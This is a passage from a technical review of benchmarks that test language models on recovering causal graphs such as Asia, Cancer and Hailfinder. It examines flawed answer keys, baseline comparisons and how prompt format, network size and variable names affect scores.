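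| Survey | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Asia | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Sachs | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Child | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Insurance | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Water | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mildew | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Alarm | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
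| Hailfinder | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Hepar II | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Always answering "no" gives higher accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo on 11 of the 12 networks, all except Earthquake. GPT-4-Turbo has a higher F1 score than this baseline on 9 of the 12, but the margin is below 0.03 on Child, Water and Hepar II. Of the ten open models' 120 F1 scores on these networks, only four are higher than the baseline's, two of them by just 0.0001.

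Other open models also came close to the accuracy of always answering "yes". InternLM-7B and InternLM-20B never exceeded it by more than 0.04 on any of the 12 networks. An appendix table lists OPT-2.7B among the models that could not understand the prompts, yet its scores count towards the averages. OPT and the original LLaMA models were trained to continue text rather than to follow instructions, so a low score may mean only that a model did not respond to the prompt as a question. The comparison between open and proprietary models therefore partly measures how well they follow instructions, and it is weak evidence of how much the smaller models knew about subjects such as smoking and cancer.

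### Symmetric questions, directed key

The same arithmetic shows that Zhou and colleagues marked the three symmetric wordings with a directed key. "Are cancer and smoking causally related?" should have the same answer as "Are smoking and cancer causally related?" With a symmetric key for these wordings, always answering "yes" on Cancer would have been right for 13 of the 25 pairs in each one, and its average accuracy over all five wordings would have been 0.456. The printed figure is 0.36, which is what always answering "yes" gets if every wording has the same directed key. So when a model says "yes" to both orders of a causally related pair, one of the answers is marked wrong.

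This has a large effect on the scores of a model that answers correctly. Consider again a model that affirms the eight true causal statements about Cancer, of which the key accepts four, and denies the rest. Its accuracy on the two directional wordings is 21/25 = 0.84. On the three symmetric wordings, it says "yes" to those eight pairs in both orders, and the key accepts only four of the sixteen answers, so its accuracy is 13/25 = 0.52. Over all five wordings, its accuracy is 0.65 and its macro F1 is 0.61, below GPT-4-Turbo's 0.76 and 0.63.

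So GPT-4-Turbo's scores on Cancer cannot show that it lacks causal knowledge. A low score on a large network such as Hailfinder is more informative. Hailfinder has 66 edges, and GPT-4-Turbo gave about 1,320 wrong answers per wording on it. Some of these errors were reversed or indirect edges, but the model clearly also connected variables very freely.

### The second set of causality questions

Zhou and colleagues introduce the second set as a way to find the directions of edges once the skeleton is known. Guessing would have an accuracy of about 0.5 if the models only had to orient known edges. But the open models' accuracies on Cancer are mostly multiples of 1/150 (LLaMA-7B's 0.5933 is 89/150), as they would be if the models answered six questions about each of the 25 pairs, not just the known edges.

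Averaged over the 13 models, F1 on these questions ranges from 0.42 on Earthquake to 0.13 on Hailfinder, and accuracy from 0.51 to 0.22. The average SHD is 12 on Earthquake and 2,144 on Hailfinder, while a graph with no edges would score 4 and 66. The average SHD of 76 given for Barley, slightly better than the empty graph's 84, is almost certainly a mistake. Average accuracy on Barley is 0.40 across 2,304 pairs, which implies about 1,400 wrong answers. The three GPT models also all have SHD values above 100 on Barley, and the open models were less accurate than the GPT models.

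A bigger problem is that each of the three GPT models has the same F1 and accuracy on Alarm, Water and Hailfinder, to four decimal places, as on the first set of questions. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on Water, for example, is 0.9182 in both tests. Two different sets of questions would not produce nine identical pairs of scores, so the paper probably reuses the first test's results for these networks.

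The answer key may also be wrong. On the same 12 networks, OPT-2.7B's average score again exactly matches what a constant "yes" would earn if only direct causal links counted as correct. But the six questions should have different right answers. In Asia, eight pairs have a direct causal link and ten have an indirect one, so a constant "yes" should score higher on the question about indirect causes. The match suggests that Zhou and colleagues marked every question against the same list of direct links. If so, a model that correctly says a visit to Asia causes something else that affects the X-ray would be marked wrong. The other possibility is that they copied these scores from the first test as well.

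### Chains, forks and colliders

The second set of questions produced one of the paper's best-known findings, that language models "struggle with collider structures but excel at chain structures". The finding is based on the F1 scores in the table.

| Pattern | Open models | Proprietary models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (A→B→C) | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Fork (A←B→C) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
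| Collider (A→B←C) | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Chains have the highest score, but an F1 of 0.49 is not strong, and Zhou and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the differences between the three patterns are not significant. Open models do equally well on forks and colliders, so the evidence that colliders are especially difficult comes from the three proprietary models.

The figures for the proprietary models have a serious flaw. Zhou and colleagues report accuracies of 0.4760, 0.4654, 0.5729, 0.4758 and 0.4442 for two versions of the direct question, two of the chain question and one of the fork question. An appendix lists the same five numbers, in the same order, as the proprietary models' accuracy on five wordings of the *correlation* question, such as "Do Var. A and Var. B have a connection?" The F1 scores in the two tables always differ by 0.027 (0.0271 in one case). Separate experiments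 could not agree like this by chance, so at least one of the tables does not contain what its caption describes.

The figures by pattern also conflict with the results by network. In the results by network, the three GPT models have an average accuracy of 0.65 on the second set of questions. In the breakdown by pattern, their accuracy is at most 0.57 on every type of question, and an average cannot be higher than all of its parts.

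Only the collider row of the proprietary results has no duplicate among the correlation scores. So the gap between 0.49 and 0.37 may compare two different experiments, and it should not count as evidence that language models find colliders harder. The idea is still plausible. To recognise a collider, a model has to know that two variables share an effect, which people write about less often than a cause and its consequence. But testing it would require a key for each question and a full set of new results. (Zhou and colleagues also tested long chains of the form "if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", on which most of the larger models scored 89% or more, but those prompts state every link.)

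### Dense graphs and a reversed definition

Zhou and colleagues define network sparsity as 1 minus the share of possible edges that a graph contains, so a higher value means fewer edges. They report that the models' graphs are "dense", with sparsity mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, and that the proprietary models, with values below 0.5, produce more economical graphs. Both statements are backwards under this definition.

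The accuracy scores show that the description is right and the definition is wrong. On Mildew, the average sparsity is 0.78 and the average accuracy is 0.23. If the models had left 78% of pairs unconnected, they could have been wrong about at most the 22% they connected plus the 4% that are true edges, so accuracy would be at least 0.74. The sparsity figure must therefore be the share of pairs that the models connected. On average, they connected about three quarters of all possible pairs on Mildew, where the true share is 4%.

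The benchmark's most reliable general result is that the 2023 models answered "yes" far too often, and that the proprietary models did so less than the open ones. This result is consistent with the accuracy scores, the SHD values and the always-"yes" pattern, and it does not depend on the suspect tables.

### Later additions and the released data

The renamed version of the paper adds tests with worked examples in the prompt and with fine-tuning (further training on the task). For fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues sampled small parts of each network, turned pairs of variables into yes/no questions, and excluded training pairs from the test on the same network. LLaMA-7B's average F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.39 after training on the network it was later tested on, and to 0.37 after training on a selection of networks. GPT-4-Turbo's rose from 0.39 to 0.41.

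The gains are modest, and it is unclear how Zhou and colleagues obtained the GPT figures. They say they used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters inside a model, for every model they fine-tuned. Outside researchers cannot do this to GPT-4-Turbo themselves because OpenAI has not released its weights, and the paper does not describe another method.

The results with worked examples list some baseline F1 scores under the wrong networks. The baseline for Alarm is 0.2176, which is the average for Child in the main results, where Alarm has 0.2524. The baselines for Barley, Child, Insurance, Mildew and Water are also those of other networks. Separately, the F1 for GPT-4 on Water with background knowledge in the prompt is 0.0148 in one appendix table and 0.4648 in another.

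Other researchers can check some of these points in *CausalBN-Bench Dataset*, the public release that accompanies the paper. It has 583 data files, including the prompts, the original networks and the generated labels. From the labels, researchers could tell whether the symmetric questions have a directed answer key and whether the questions about common causes have their own key. The release does not list the models' answers among its contents, so anyone who wants corrected scores would have to rerun the models.

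## Does it matter how the question is put?

Zhou and colleagues asked about two variables at a time and accepted only "yes" or "no". Other researchers have given models three variables at a time, or all of them at once, and asked for a list of edges. GPT-4o makes about two and a half times as many errors on the same small graphs when asked about pairs of variables as when asked once for the whole graph.

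### Six ways of asking

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) sorts the methods into two groups, those that ask about pairs and those that aim at the full graph. In practice there are at least six procedures:

- Every pair. The model gets a separate question about each pair of variables.
- Every triplet. The model draws a small graph without loops among three variables. Each pair turns up in several triplets, so a vote settles whether it gets an edge.
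- Breadth-first expansion. The model names the variables that nothing else on the list affects, and then says, one variable at a time, what each variable causes.
- One prompt for the whole graph. The model sees every variable and returns a list of edges.
- Self-revision. The model rereads the edges from its whole-graph answer and names the wrong ones, which the researchers delete.
- A vote among "experts". The same model answers several times, each time under a different professional profile, and an edge needs a majority.

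A set of n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triplets, while breadth-first expansion needs at most n + 1 queries.

| Network | Variables | Every pair | Every triplet | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Asia | 8 | 28 | 56 | 9 |
| Child | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 21 |
| Alarm | 37 | 666 | 7,770 | 38 |
| Pathfinder | 109 | 5,886 | 209,934 | 110 |

The last three methods need the same few queries for any network. The single prompt takes one query and self-revision takes two. The expert vote, as Babakov and colleagues tested it, takes eight (two to write the profiles and two for each of three experts), plus any needed to remove loops.

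### Pairs

*Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) proves that even a perfect expert, asked only about pairs of variables, draws the wrong graph when the network has indirect effects. The expert's SHD equals the number of indirect effects. The paper proposes taking only a causal order from the model, a ranking in which causes come before their effects. A perfect expert always gets this order right, because indirect causes also come before their effects. Smoking, for example, comes before the X-ray result whether or not cancer lies between them.

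Real models also give inconsistent answers to pairwise questions. GPT-4's graph for Child, built from such questions, had an SHD of 148, compared with 25 for an empty graph. It also contained more than 10,000 loops, so it had no causal order. Vashishtha and colleagues tried adding the names of all the variables, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning to the pairwise prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This lowered the SHD on Child from 177 to 138, still far worse than the empty graph.

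### Triplets

In the triplet method, the model sees three variables at a time and must avoid loops among them. On the Child network, each pair appears in 18 triplets, so it gets 18 votes. GPT-4 breaks ties. If the merged graph still has loops, the method deletes the edges on which the votes were most divided.

The paper includes a proof that triplets reduce errors, but its arithmetic is wrong. The proof assumes an expert who misjudges any pair with probability ε, judges the pairs C–A, C–B and A–B in that order, and never closes a loop. Averaged over the 25 possible loop-free graphs on three variables, the printed formula gives an error on A–B of about 0.52ε for small ε. The correct figure is 1.08ε, slightly worse than the ε from asking about the pair alone. The ban on loops helps only in the 4 graphs with a chain from A through C to B, or the reverse, where it removes one of two wrong answers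 and halves the error. This lowers the average to 0.92ε, but an earlier mistake can create a false chain that rules out the correct answer, which adds 0.16ε. Any real gain from triplets must therefore come from the repeated votes and the extra context.

The results improved, but on larger graphs most of the gain came from deleting uncertain edges. GPT-3.5-Turbo's triplet graph for Child had an SHD of 138, the same as the best pairwise prompt, and at least 391 loops. The deletions reduced the SHD to 28, which is worse than an empty graph, and left 10 of the 20 variables with no edges. On a 22-variable part of a network for diagnosing nerve pain, they reduced the SHD from 151 to 24, against 25 for an empty graph, and left 13 variables with no edges. The causal order for Child was nearly perfect, with only one true edge running backwards, but the order is not meaningful for variables without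 edges.

Smaller models gained from triplets too. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an SHD of 69 on Child, less than half of GPT-4's 148 with pairs. (GPT-4 still broke the ties.)

More context appears to have helped further, although Vashishtha and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they tested groups of four variables. In their results, SHD fell from 14 to 6 on Asia, from 30 to 19 on a network about Covid-19 and from 28 to 14 on one about Alzheimer's disease.

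The form of the question affects people as well. Fifteen annotators with undergraduate training in science or engineering answered questions about four small networks. Their answers to pairwise questions produced loops on two of the networks, and their answers to triplet questions produced none. Triplets also lowered the average SHD on the Survey network from 6.3 to 3.7. The comparison is biased towards triplets, though, because the researchers broke tied votes by looking at the true graph.

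### Breadth-first expansion

*Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the breadth-first method, which is designed to avoid the growth in queries. The program first gives the model descriptions of all the variables, and the model picks those that no other variable affects. In the Asia network, these are the visit to Asia and smoking. The program puts them in a queue, takes the first, shows the model the edges found so far and prompts it for the variables that this one causes. New variables join the queue. The program leaves out any edge that would close a loop.

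On Asia, GPT-4 named seven edges using breadth-first expansion, all of them correct, for an F1 of 0.93. With pairwise questions, it named 20 edges and its F1 was 0.50. On Child, breadth-first expansion had an F1 of 0.46. For pairwise questions, the paper's appendix reports 61 claimed edges and an F1 of 0.23. The main table gives both methods the same scores on Child, but this appears to be a copying error. All these scores are somewhat inflated because Jiralerspong and colleagues tried four temperature settings and reported the best.

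The method was also run on the full nerve pain network, which has 221 variables and 770 edges. Querying every pair of variables would take 24,310 queries. GPT-4 predicted 331 edges, of which 58% were correct, and found a quarter of the true edges. Its normalised SHD works out at about 0.93, slightly better than an empty graph's.

The method's success on Asia has not carried over to other networks. When Vashishtha and colleagues reran it with GPT-4, they got an SHD of 1 on Asia but 30 on Child. With GPT-3.5-Turbo they report loops on Child, which the method's own check should prevent, so their version may have left the check out. One weakness of the method is that early mistakes lead to later ones. If the model neither names a variable at the start nor picks it later as an effect, it is never asked what that variable causes, and the graph is missing all of the variable's outgoing edges.

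### One comparison on the same graphs

These studies used different networks, models and descriptions, so their scores are hard to compare. Babakov and colleagues built CausalGraphBench to compare the methods directly. They started with 163 networks and kept 35. Nineteen were available as machine-readable files, and the researchers transcribed the other 16 from diagrams in papers, mostly choosing graphs with at most 20 variables.

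Every method receives the same description of the network's purpose and field, and the same clear name for each variable. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions from the original papers. They can hint at the direction of the edges. For example, GPT-4o described a bridge design network as using facts such as span length to predict features such as bridge type. Such hints do not bias the comparison between methods, but they may improve every method's scores.

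The researchers tested the proprietary GPT-4o and two open models, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. For each graph, they also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o and a copy of Llama-3.1 on the other graphs. To limit costs, they used pairs and triplets only on the 10 graphs with up to 10 variables, and breadth-first expansion only on the 30 with up to 50. The table gives the average normalised SHD, where an empty graph scores 1.

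| Graphs | Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 variables | Every pair | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| | Every triplet | 2.02 | 2.08 | 1.87 |
| | Breadth-first | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| | One prompt | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.68 |
| | Self-revision | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| | Expert vote | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.64 | – | 0.80 |
| Up to 50 variables | Breadth-first | 1.66 | 1.72 | 2.52 |
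| | One prompt | 0.96 | 1.11 | 2.28 |
| | Self-revision | 0.93 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| | Expert vote | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| | Fine-tuned | 1.02 | – | 1.50 |
| All 35 | One prompt | 1.00 | 1.14 | 2.21 |
| | Self-revision | 0.96 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| | Expert vote | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | – | 1.43 |

Asking about pairs or triplets of variables, or expanding the graph breadth-first, scores worse than an empty graph with every model and at every graph size. Methods that show GPT-4o all the variables at once comfortably beat the empty graph on small graphs. But over all 35 graphs, a single prompt to GPT-4o scores the same as an empty graph.

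The methods also make different kinds of errors. For GPT-4o, Babakov and colleagues measured invented and missed edges separately, again as a proportion of the true edges.

| Graphs | Method | Invented | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 variables | Every pair | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| | Every triplet | 2.04 | 0.10 |
| | Breadth-first | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| | One prompt | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| | Expert vote | 0.44 | 0.36 |
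| | Fine-tuned | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| All 35 | One prompt | 0.33 | 0.68 |

(The triplet figures add up to 2.14, not the 2.02 in the other table.) With pairwise prompts, GPT-4o finds about 82% of the true edges, but only about a third of the edges it reports are correct. With a single prompt, it finds 61% of the true edges, and about 70% of those it reports are correct. Someone who mainly needs high recall could reasonably prefer the pairwise answers, despite their worse SHD.

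On all 35 graphs, one prompt finds about a third of the edges, and about half of its claims are correct. This is more useful than an empty graph with the same SHD. Some edges may be missing because even the larger models reached their output length limits before listing every edge.

### Why pairs do so badly

Babakov and colleagues suggest that asking about two variables makes the model overrate the link between them and overlook the graph as a whole. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the prompts ask different things. The whole-graph prompt asks for direct causes and lists every variable. The pairwise prompt asks whether changing one factor will change the other, and although its format instructions mention direct effects, it does not list the other variables. The pairwise wording therefore encourages models to report indirect effects, which the answer key counts as errors.

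This penalty can be calculated for three of the ten small graphs. A perfect expert who said yes to every true effect, direct or indirect, would have a normalised SHD of 1.0 on Cancer, 0.5 on Asia (which Babakov and colleagues use without the variable "either") and 0.62 on the bridge network. GPT-4o added 1.49 false edges per true edge when asked about pairs, so perhaps half of these errors come from the question and half from the model. A fair test would add the word "directly" and the full list of variables to the pairwise prompt. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that they used a basic version of pairwise questioning.

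Babakov and colleagues' triplet results also seem to contradict those of Vashishtha and colleagues, who found that triplets worked better than pairs. But they do not mention deleting uncertain edges, a step that accounted for most of the improvement on the larger graphs in the earlier study.

### Revision, votes and fine-tuning

Babakov and colleagues found that the more elaborate whole-graph methods did not reliably improve GPT-4o's results. Over all 35 graphs, the methods did not differ significantly for GPT-4o (p = 0.51) or Llama-3.3 (p = 0.81).

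Differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little, because chance alone can produce them. The self-revision step can only delete edges, so it can never reduce the number of missed ones. Yet GPT-4o's share of missed true edges was 0.65 with revision and 0.68 without, so the two runs must have started from different first answers.

Llama-3.1 did benefit. Its single-prompt graphs scored 2.21 over all 35 networks because it claimed far too many edges. Revision reduced this to 1.29 and the expert vote to 1.09. A majority vote removes edges that only one "expert" proposes, which helps a model that proposes too many. Llama-3.1 also often returned answers in the wrong format, and the researchers had to repair some by hand.

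On small graphs, fine-tuning improved Llama-3.1 from 1.68 to 0.80 but made no difference to GPT-4o. Over all graphs, the fine-tuned GPT-4o missed fewer edges (0.56 against 0.68) but added more false ones (0.56 against 0.33), so its SHD was worse. Babakov and colleagues think more varied training data might help. They trained on only one ordering of each edge list, although any order is correct. Zhou and colleagues also got small gains from fine-tuning.

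### The effect of a single word

Small changes in wording have large effects even within pairwise questioning. Zhou and colleagues compared their five general wordings. The table gives the averages for the three proprietary models, along with the share of pairs they connected, which the paper calls sparsity.

| Wording | Accuracy | F1 | Share of pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A cause B? | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
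| Does A influence B? | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Is there causality between A and B? | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Is there a causal connection between A and B? | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Are A and B causally related? | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The models answered "yes" for 13% of pairs when asked about "cause" and 47% when asked about "influence". On average, about 8% of pairs are true edges. Accuracy is therefore higher with "cause" mainly because the models answer "no" more often, and always answering "no" would give an average accuracy of 0.92. F1 changes much less, from 0.35 to 0.41. The wording mostly affects how readily a model answers "yes", and has less effect on whether it picks the right pairs. "Influence" is also a looser word, so a model that answers "yes" to it more often is not necessarily wrong.

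The open models said "yes" to at least 85% of pairs in every wording, and their accuracy never exceeded 0.33.

The proprietary models' accuracy over the five wordings averages 0.67 in these results but 0.74 in the paper's main results, which are supposed to average the same five questions. The gap between "cause" and "influence" is far larger than this discrepancy, but the smaller gaps between the other wordings are not reliable.

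### Encyclopedia text

Zhou and colleagues also added text about each variable to the prompt, taken from Wikipedia and similar sites. F1 averaged over the models fell on 8 of the 13 networks they report and rose on 5. The largest rise was on Mildew, from 0.15 to 0.21, and the largest fall was on Barley, from 0.25 to 0.18.

The scores with and without text are not directly comparable. The scores without text are averages over 13 models, but the researchers left out the three open models with more than 30 billion parameters when they added text, because the longer prompts took too much time to run. They report that the proprietary models improved on every network, and suggest that the smaller open models could not handle the longer prompts.

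The text itself may also be of limited use. It describes each variable separately and need not mention how the two are related. In the printed example, the passage on visiting Asia begins by admitting that the term has no specific medical meaning, and the passage on tuberculosis ends in a bare list of headings. For variables with names like "s2251" in the Water network, there is no encyclopedia entry to find. (Clearer variable names also raised scores on most networks, but not on those with codes for names.)

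### A table of data, with the network's name on it

In another test, Zhou and colleagues added 500 records drawn from the network to the prompt. They sent the records in five blocks of 100 rows over several turns of a conversation, then asked the usual question about two variables. Only the GPT models could process the data. Scores improved on small and medium networks but not on large ones, and the combination of names, encyclopedia text and data worked best.

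These gains may not depend on the data. The printed prompt describes the blocks as belonging to "the Bayesian network named Asia", and a model trained on text about this well-known example could recall its edges from the name without using the records. Such recall is plausible because GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, can list Asia's variables when told only where the network was published. The printed reply also shows no sign of statistical analysis. It contains Python code for joining the blocks, and the model then answers "Yes" when asked whether a visit to Asia and tuberculosis are causally related.

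Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5-Turbo could read tables with at most seven variables and 500 records. The Asia network has eight variables, so the data could not have helped that model much on most of the networks. GPT-4-Turbo could handle up to 78 variables. To separate the two explanations, researchers could send the same table without the network's name, or a table from a different network under the name "Asia".

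Even the best format did not produce good graphs. With names, text and data together, GPT-4-Turbo had a lower SHD than an empty graph on only 1 of 14 networks, Earthquake, where it made one error. It tied with the empty graph on Asia and Cancer.

Jiralerspong and colleagues provide better evidence that data can help. They gave GPT-4 the correlations between the current variable and the others, which are much easier to read than 500 rows of data. Their prompt describes the subject, and the printed example does not name the network. Correlations from 10,000 records raised the F1 of breadth-first expansion on Child from 0.46 to 0.63. On Asia, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.89 because the model found the one edge it had missed but added two false ones. With pairwise questions, the correlations raised F1 on Child only from 0.23 to 0.25.

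### Worked examples and probabilities

Zhou and colleagues also tried adding one or three solved examples to the prompt, taken from other networks so that they would not reveal the answers. They report gains on all three tasks, the largest on the skeleton and the smallest on correlation. The size of the gains on causality is hard to judge because of the misplaced baseline scores.

Their last experiment replaces the "yes" or "no" answer with an estimate of how strong the causal link is, which they get by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the probability the model assigns to "yes". This could address the main fault of pairwise questioning. A model that answers "yes" for half of all pairs may still give real edges a higher probability than false ones, in which case a stricter cut-off would remove many of the false edges. Choosing the cut-off would require some networks with known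 answers that are not in the test.

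## Why do scores differ so much from one network to another?

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's F1 ranges from 0.70 on Earthquake to 0.36 on Hailfinder. The two networks differ in size, in variable names and in subject, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. F1 also falls on larger networks even if a model judges every pair of variables equally well, which accounts for part of the gap.

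### Why F1 falls with size

Suppose a model finds 80% of the real edges in any network and wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of the unconnected pairs. The table gives its ordinary F1, calculated for the "yes" class only.

| Network | Variables | Real edges found | False edges | F1 | F1 of always "yes" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 3.2 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Asia | 8 | 6.4 of 8 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
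| Alarm | 37 | 36.8 of 46 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 7.5 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 52.8 of 66 | 151 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 9.3 |

Larger networks have more unconnected pairs for each real edge, so the same error rate produces more false edges. The model's F1 therefore halves from Cancer to Hailfinder, although its skill is the same. The ratio of its F1 to the score for always answering "yes" nearly quadruples, so a rising ratio does not show that a model is better at large networks.

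In the CausalBN-Bench results, the average F1 of the 13 models falls from 0.42 on Earthquake to 0.13 on Hailfinder, and the score for always answering "yes" falls from 0.36 to 0.04 on the same networks. Several of the models answered "yes" to almost everything, so the 13-model average mostly follows that baseline.

On Cancer, GPT-4-Turbo's macro F1 is 1.4 times the score from always answering "no", but on Hailfinder it is only 0.7 times that score. Its ratio to always answering "yes" rises from 1.8 on Cancer to 9 on Hailfinder because macro F1 also counts correct "no" answers. On Hailfinder, always answering "no" would score 13 times as high as always answering "yes".

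### Newer models also miss more edges in large networks

Kitson and Constantinou (2026) report ordinary F1 scores for a wider range of networks in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*. They asked three inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) for the direct edges of 26 networks, listing all of a network's variables in one prompt, and merged 18 answers per network into one graph. The table groups their scores by network size and adds the always-"yes" baseline, calculated from the number of variables and edges.

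| Variables | Networks | Average F1 | Average F1 of always "yes" | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 20 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| 22 to 40 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 5.7 |
| 48 to 70 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 6.7 |

These models show the same pattern as the imaginary model with constant skill, except that they got worse at finding edges. Their F1 and SHD together roughly indicate that they found all 8 of Asia's edges, about 32 of Alarm's 46 and about 26 of Hailfinder's 66. But they did not wrongly join a larger share of unconnected pairs. That share was about 6% on Asia and between 1% and 2% on the other two.

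Network size affects the two methods of questioning differently. With yes/no questions about pairs of variables, the 2023 models predicted far too many edges. When newer models list the whole graph, they miss more of the real edges as networks grow.

### Is there a limit at about 50 variables?

Zhou and colleagues put the upper limit of the models' ability at about 50 variables. Elsewhere they write that performance drops sharply on networks larger than Win95pts, which has 76 variables, but they give no scores for any such network.

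Their published scores do not show a sudden drop at 50. GPT-4-Turbo has a higher F1 on Hepar II (70 variables) and Win95pts than on Barley (48), Alarm (37) or Sachs (11). This is weak evidence either way, because most of these scores are close to what always answering "no" would earn. But the newer results show no sudden drop at 50 either. Kitson and Constantinou report an F1 of 0.42 on Hepar II, 0.39 on Barley and 0.38 on a 40-variable network about accidents at sea. (That network is also called "earthquake" but has nothing to do with the five-variable one.)

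For a stronger model, the largest drop comes at a much smaller network size. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for whole graphs, using names, descriptions and information on each variable's distribution. Its average SHD was 0 on Asia and 0.6 on Cancer, but 21.6 on Child, which has 20 variables and 25 edges. SHD per true edge was 0.86 on Child, 0.68 on Insurance (27 variables) and 0.91 on Alarm. These scores ignore the direction of edges that observational data cannot orient. The small networks are also the most famous, so the model may have recalled their graphs.

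*Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) argues that model performance often drops sharply at a capacity limit instead of declining smoothly. That may be true of a particular model and prompt, but the results above do not support one limit for all networks. A fair test would vary size alone, for example by asking one model about increasingly large parts of the same network.

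### Edges per variable

Networks of similar size can have very different numbers of edges. The table lists the ten networks with 27 to 40 variables in the study by Kitson and Constantinou, ordered by edges per variable.

| Network | Variables | Edges per variable | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property investment | 27 | 1.1 | 0.81 |
| Alarm | 37 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Mildew | 35 | 1.3 | 0.70 |
| Estuary ecology | 30 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
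| Marine ecosystem | 38 | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| Accidents at sea | 40 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| Insurance | 27 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Water | 32 | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| Childhood diarrhoea | 28 | 2.4 | 0.46 |
| Urinary infection in children | 36 | 3.0 | 0.52 |

The five networks with the fewest edges per variable have an average F1 of 0.66, and the other five average 0.49. The always-"yes" baseline shows the opposite pattern, with higher scores on networks with more edges.

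The models seem to list too few edges for such networks. On the urinary network, which has 109 edges, they listed 40 to 50, of which about 40 were correct. On a pneumonia network with 62 variables and 171 edges, they listed about 75, of which about 31 were correct, giving the lowest F1 of the 26 networks (0.25). The prompt may have contributed, because it limited answers to edges with at least a 50% chance of existing. Among the 11 smallest networks, the number of edges per variable has no clear effect on F1.

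### Variable names

To test the effect of names, Zhou and colleagues looked up what each variable meant on Wikipedia and sites such as bnlearn, then replaced unclear names with descriptive ones. F1 and accuracy rose for most of the models. For example, "Asia" became "Visiting to Asia", and the two names led to opposite causal judgments. A model that reads "Asia" as a continent has little reason to connect it with tuberculosis.

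A clearer name can also mislead, as their example shows. In the published graph, visiting Asia affects only tuberculosis and the variables downstream of it, and is statistically independent of lung cancer. But they suggest that the visit could lead to respiratory disease and then to lung cancer, so the new name should help a model see a link between the visit and lung cancer. A model that followed this reasoning would lose marks.

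Renaming made almost no difference on Water and Mildew, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to names such as "s2251" that have no meaning in outside sources. GPT-4-Turbo still has an accuracy of 0.92 on Water, the highest of the 14 networks, and its F1 of 0.50 there is higher than on five other networks.

This is because the model answered "no" to nearly every question about Water. Its accuracy and macro F1 imply that it predicted about 21 edges per wording, of which about two were real. Random guessing would get one or two right out of 21. Its F1 for "yes" answers alone is therefore about 0.04, compared with 0.12 for always answering "yes". With meaningless names, the model had almost no knowledge of the network, but its "no" answers still raised its score.

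Kitson and Constantinou gave the variables in every network descriptive names to make famous networks harder to recognise. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the names from each network's definition and original publication, changing "asia" to "endemic_travel", for example. With the new names, Mildew's F1 was 0.70, the fifth-highest of the 26 networks, so its low scores in the earlier test were probably largely due to its original labels. Water still scored only 0.40, perhaps because the network has four identical parts and a model that misjudges a link in one repeats the mistake in the others.

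Hints in the variable names appear to explain little of the difference between networks. The model that wrote the names had seen the correct graph, so a name could give away an arrow. For example, "Unstable_cargo_loading" and "stability_loss" practically state a cause and its effect. The researchers had another Claude model rate how strongly the names in 25 of the networks hinted at the graph, from 0 to 10. The 11 networks rated 6 or 7 have an average F1 of 0.59, and the 14 rated 4 have an average of 0.57. However, the ratings are only a model's judgment.

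Descriptions of the variables help less than clear names do. Kitson and Constantinou also compared prompts that gave only the variable names with prompts that added each variable's type, description and possible values. After they combined the answers with graphs learned from data, F1 was 0.70 with names alone and 0.73 with the fuller prompt.

### Subject matter

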